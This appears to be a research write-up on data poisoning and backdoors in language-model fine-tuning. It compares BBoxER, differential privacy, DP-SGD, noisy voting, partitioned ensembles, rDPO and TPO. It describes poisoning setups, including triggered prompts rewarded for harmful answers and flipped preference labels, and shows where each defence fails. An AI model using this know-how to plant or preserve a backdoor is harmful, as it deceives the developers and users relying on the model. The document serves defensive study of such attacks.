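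Researchers could poison GSM8K with the 200 triggered prompts from the attack by Guo and colleagues, in which harmful responses earn a reward. They could then train Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on this data with BBoxER, score-based evolution strategies and GRPO, stopping each after a gain of 3 points on clean problems. All three should adjust only the normalisation layers, since BBoxER might otherwise look safer just because it changes fewer parameters. An extra GRPO run should adjust the whole model. The researchers would then measure compliance with new harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and repeat the test with different amounts of poison and clean data.

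I would not assume that BBoxER would pass. A candidate that complied with the poisoned prompts 10 percentage points more often would gain 20 points. That is about the chance variation between two equally good models that differ on 5% of GSM8K, so the poison could determine which candidate wins many rounds. The optimiser would then select for harmful answers as well as correct ones. Random changes to the normalisation layers might make the model more compliant in general, not only when the trigger is present, in which case ordinary safety tests could catch it.

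The BBoxER part of the test would take about 670 GPU-hours, with 300 rounds per run, four levels of poison and five seeds per level.

Another experiment should start from a backdoored model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) plants a backdoor using poisoned film reviews, fine-tunes the model on clean reviews, then fine-tunes it on programming tasks and GSM8K. Repeating this sequence with BBoxER in place of the GSM8K stage would show how much of an existing backdoor survives BBoxER.

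## Other ways to limit one example's influence

Developers can limit one example's influence while still training with gradients. Adding noise during training can mask the effect of any single example, and training many models on separate data confines a poisoned example to one of them. Changing the loss function can also reduce the effect of false labels.

### Differential privacy

A training method is differentially private if altering one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of models S,

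P(the model trained on D′ is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the model trained on D is in S) + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise that the developer adds during training. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small extra allowance. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

Let S contain every model with the attacker's backdoor. If the attacker alters m examples, the pure inequality applies m times, so the probability of getting a backdoored model grows by a factor of at most e^(mε). With ε = 1 and m = 5, the factor is 148. If one clean run in 10,000 would produce the backdoor by chance, at most 1.5% of poisoned runs would produce it. With ten altered examples, the factor is 22,026, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits this attack.

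*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) used this property to prove limits on poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls differential privacy a strong defence because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker's goal, but also a weak one because it needs added noise and a restricted attacker.

BBoxER's Theorem 2 limits the chance of any change to the model, whereas this bound limits the chance of the change the attacker wants. This bound holds for every dataset, including one in which the honest votes are tied. However, it assumes that the attacker does not know the noise, an assumption that *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) states explicitly and that Theorem 2 does not require.

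### Clipping and noise in training

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. For each batch, the software computes every example's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed length C, a step called clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to each entry of the sum, and uses the result to update the parameters. The noise has standard deviation zC, where the developer chooses z.

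Without clipping, a flipped preference pair can pull 20 times as hard as a correct one. Setting the clipping threshold C to the length of a typical clean gradient prevents this. But clipping doesn't change the direction of the pull, and clean examples hardly oppose a pull that concerns only triggered prompts, so the noise has to hide the remaining influence. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments by Hong and colleagues in which poisoned gradients were longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions. Clipping reduced the difference in length, and noise reduced the difference in direction.

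With z = 1 and 8 billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 89,000 times C, while 128 clipped gradients add up to at most 128 times C. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, whereas the useful parts of the gradients accumulate. Training only Llama's 266,240 normalisation weights reduces the noise to about 516 times C.

DP-SGD also has a nonzero δ, which grows quickly with the number of poisoned examples. For m examples, the extra allowance becomes

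δ × (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, this term alone exceeds 5% at 12 poisoned examples, however unlikely the backdoor was under clean training. To cover the 200 poisoned prompts that Guo and colleagues used, ε would have to be about 0.05 and δ would have to be below one in a million.

Labiad and colleagues set ε to 8 in the private training run they compared with BBoxER. This allows one altered example to multiply an attack's chance of success by up to 2,981. If δ was 1/7,473, about the largest value normally acceptable for GSM8K, two altered examples would bring the extra allowance to 40%. Even with this weak guarantee, private training improved the model's accuracy only about a quarter as much as five passes of ordinary fine-tuning did. Private training can be only modestly slower, however. Labiad and colleagues cite an implementation by Bu and colleagues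 that ran at 0.83 times the speed of non-private training.

More data increases the number of poisoned examples that training can tolerate. In the standard analysis, ε is roughly proportional to the batch size times the square root of the number of steps, divided by z and by the size of the dataset. If the developer keeps the noise, batch size and number of passes fixed, ε falls in proportion to 1/√s and the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to √s, the same rate as in Theorem 2. If the developer fixes the number of steps instead of the number of passes, the tolerable number grows in proportion to s.

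### Whether private training stops attacks in practice

Experiments have given conflicting results on how the guarantee relates to real attacks. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* reports an attack on two private learners that did less damage than the theory permits. The protection may be better than the formula implies, or the attack may not have been the best one available.

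Results on backdoors are less encouraging. According to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, an early study of DP-SGD found some protection against certain poisoning attacks but little against backdoors, and Jagielski and Oprea later argued that differential privacy can't serve as a poisoning defence by itself. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the noise needed to reduce a poisoning attack's success below 15% lowered validation accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Those were image classifiers trained from scratch, so the drop in accuracy could be quite different for a language model that has already learned most of what it needs.

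The closest work on preference training is about privacy. Labiad and colleagues describe a method by Yu and colleagues that trains a language model with differential privacy to write synthetic user instructions, then selects a set resembling the real ones. Models trained on these instructions, including with RLHF, performed about as well as non-private models. This should also limit an attacker who plants triggers in the original instructions, because later stages use only the synthetic ones. It wouldn't limit a corrupt annotator who labels the responses afterwards.

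### BBoxER's privacy claim

Labiad and colleagues have weakened their own claim about differential privacy. The text dated September 2025 stated that BBoxER achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0 "for all critical data components by design". The June 2026 version considers one altered vote per round and derives ε = 0 with

δ = 3b / √(2πs),

which is the printed poisoning limit with m = 1. It then says that this δ is insufficient for differential privacy.

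With 150 rounds and s = 1,000,000 votes per round, the corrected δ is 0.36. Developers normally want δ below 1/s, which here is one in a million. Adding votes doesn't bring δ below that threshold, because BBoxER's δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√s while the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/s.

A more basic problem is that differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, but the calculation averages over random honest votes. If a candidate wins by 501 votes to 500, switching one vote changes the outcome with certainty, so no δ below 1 would cover this case.

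The original claim does hold for text that does not affect the votes, such as the exact wording of a user's question. This protects the content of conversations, but it does not stop a poisoner, who acts through the votes.

### Adding noise to the votes

The developer could make a comparison-based method differentially private by adding noise to each vote count before declaring a winner. Suppose each round has a million new voters and the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak, at a scale of 500 votes. Each altered vote can then multiply the probability of any final model by at most e^(1/500). Over 150 rounds, the maximum factor is e^0.3, or about 1.35, with one altered vote per round, and e^3, or about 20, with ten.

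If an attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with clean votes, its chance would therefore stay below 2.1% with ten corrupted votes per round. Theorem 2 gives no limit for the same numbers. This method makes the comparison less reliable, but a candidate that 50.2% of users prefer would still win about 98% of the time.

The same method fails on GSM8K, where one problem counts in all 150 rounds and can change the gap between two scores by 2 correct answers each time. Keeping the total ε at 1 requires noise with a scale of 300 correct answers under the simplest calculation, or a standard deviation of about 120 under a tighter one that allows a small δ. Both are much larger than a typical winning lead. Private voting keeps the noise small relative to the lead only when the developer has many voters and asks each of them once.

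### Splitting the data and voting

A developer can also avoid adding noise by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each, and answering every question by majority vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part. Deep partition aggregation is one version of this method.

Suppose 101 models answer a mathematics problem, and 70 give one answer while 31 give another. Nineteen corrupted models could reduce the lead to 51 against 50, and a twentieth would reverse it. The answer is therefore certified against 19 altered examples, whatever the attacker writes in them. This guarantee requires each example to stay in its part when altered, which the developer can ensure, for instance, by assigning parts by position in the dataset. If the assignment depends on the text, altering an example can move it from one part to another, which affects two models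 and reduces the certificate to nine examples.

The number of altered examples that the vote can withstand grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If a model needs 100 examples to learn the task, 10,000 examples are enough to train 100 models, and a unanimous vote withstands 49 altered examples. A million examples are enough for 10,000 models, whose unanimous vote withstands 4,999. Both figures are about half the rough limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture, so no method could do much better if the conjecture is right.

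Splitting the data leaves each model with few examples to train on. Certifying an answer against the 212 pairs that Rando and Tramèr altered would take at least 425 models, all giving the same answer. With 425 models, each would train on only 100 of their dataset's 42,500 pairs, probably too few to learn much about harmlessness.

A smaller ensemble might still stop the attack, but without a certified guarantee. If planting a backdoor in a model takes about 200 poisoned prompts regardless of dataset size, as Guo and colleagues report, an attacker would need about 10,200 to corrupt 51 of 101 models. Nobody seems to have checked whether 200 is still the right number when each model trains on such a small part of the data, and it may well be lower.

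Training the ensemble takes little more compute than training one model, since each example goes to only one member. Using it takes much more, because every answer requires 101 runs. Storing 101 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 1.6 terabytes, although copies that differ only in their normalisation weights would need almost no extra storage.

Voting is also harder with free text, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. The models could vote on each token, but a 200-token answer would need 200 safe votes in a row. Voting works better for short answers, such as a number or a choice between two responses.

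PATE, a privacy method that Labiad and colleagues mention, avoids having to keep running the whole ensemble by training one final model on its votes, with noise added. Without the noise, poisoning can change the final model only if it reverses at least one vote used to train it. The same argument applies to BBoxER, where users vote instead of models, and in both cases it weakens as the number of votes grows.

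### Losses that allow for false labels

Robust preference learning keeps one model and changes the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed provably robust DPO, or rDPO, in 2024. It assumes that each label flips independently with a known probability η. Writing L(d) for the ordinary loss −log σ(d), the corrected loss is

[(1 − η) L(d) − η L(−d)] / (1 − 2η).

This loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. With η = 0.1, a pair that contradicts the model at d = −3 has about 6 times as much influence as one that agrees at d = 3, compared with 20 times in ordinary DPO.

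rDPO's correction depends on the flips being random. When an attacker has poisoned 99% of the pairs that contain a trigger, ordinary DPO settles at a difference of 4.6 in the wrong direction. With η = 0.1, rDPO assumes that at least 10% of those labels are false, but only 1% disagree with the rest, so the correction raises the estimated probability of the attacker's preference above 1. The loss on those pairs then has no minimum, and training keeps strengthening the backdoor for as long as it runs.

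Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, take a worst-case approach. TPO is a version of DPO for cases where the data in use differ from the training data in their mix of groups, their prompts or their labels. For the labels, it supposes that an adversary may move up to a share ρ of each pair's label probability to the opposite label. The worst case has a simple form,

L(d) + ρ × max(d, 0),

which is smallest at the same d as the ordinary DPO loss when a share ρ of the labels are flipped. With ρ = 0.1, that is a difference of 2.2.

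This limits overconfidence, but it would hardly stop a trigger. In the example with 99% poisoned pairs, the minimum moves from 4.6 to 2.1, still in the wrong direction. With β at 0.1, a minimum of 2.1 still multiplies the odds of the attacker's response by about a billion. TPO spreads its allowance over all pairs, whereas a real attacker flips a few labels completely.

Jian and Yang tested the label part of TPO by flipping 10 to 40% of the pairs used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The pairs came from short social-media texts, and a reward model gave higher scores to responses that expressed fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. One attack flipped random pairs, and the other flipped those with the largest reward differences.

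Every method lost accuracy as the poisoning rate rose. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO did best, as its design would suggest. When the attacker chose which labels to flip, Dr.DPO, another robust variant, did well at low poisoning rates, but TPO did best at high ones. The ranking therefore depends on how the flipped labels are picked, and the best method for handling accidental labelling errors may not be the best against an attacker.

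The comparison at high poisoning rates is not entirely fair to rDPO, because Jian and Yang tried values of η only up to 0.2, so η could never match the true rate when 25% or more of the labels were false. They also tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer under attack may not have. Neither attack used a trigger, and the lowest poisoning rate was 20 times the 0.5% at which Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model.

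TPO's theorem shows that the trained parameters approach their ideal values as the dataset grows, but it assumes that the data are genuine samples from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover poisoned data.

Corruption-robust RLHF deals more directly with corruption chosen by an attacker. These methods assume that the attacker may have changed up to a known share of the data in any way, and they look for a policy that does well under every reward function consistent with the rest of the data. The proofs cover simplified models, typically ones in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also concern average reward, which a rare trigger barely affects. Labiad and colleagues describe certified robustness to poisoning as an open problem for language models.

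### The methods compared

The two voting methods in the table run for 150 rounds, with new voters in each round. The DP-SGD guarantee uses ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), but its accuracy loss was measured in the run with ε = 8.

| Method | Guarantee | Poison covered | Accuracy cost | Compute or data cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBoxER | At most a 5% chance that the model changes | 6 votes per round in a billion | Small gains in most tests | A billion votes per round |
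| Noisy votes | Attack's chance rises at most 20-fold | 10 votes per round in a million | Misses some small improvements | A million votes per round |
| DP-SGD | Attack's chance rises at most e^m-fold, plus the δ term | At most 11 examples before the δ term passes 5% | Gain of 2.05 points instead of 7.88 | About 1.2 times normal training |
| 101 models voting | The answer to one question stays the same | 19 examples, if the vote is 70 to 31 | Each model sees 1% of the data | 101 runs per answer |
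| rDPO | Average loss equals the loss on correct labels | Random flips at a known rate below 50% | Noisier training as the rate nears 50% | About the same as DPO |
| TPO, labels only | Limits the loss if a share ρ of each label flips | No guarantee for flips concentrated on a few pairs | 1.2 points in a test without poison on Qwen-2.5-0.5B | About the same as DPO |
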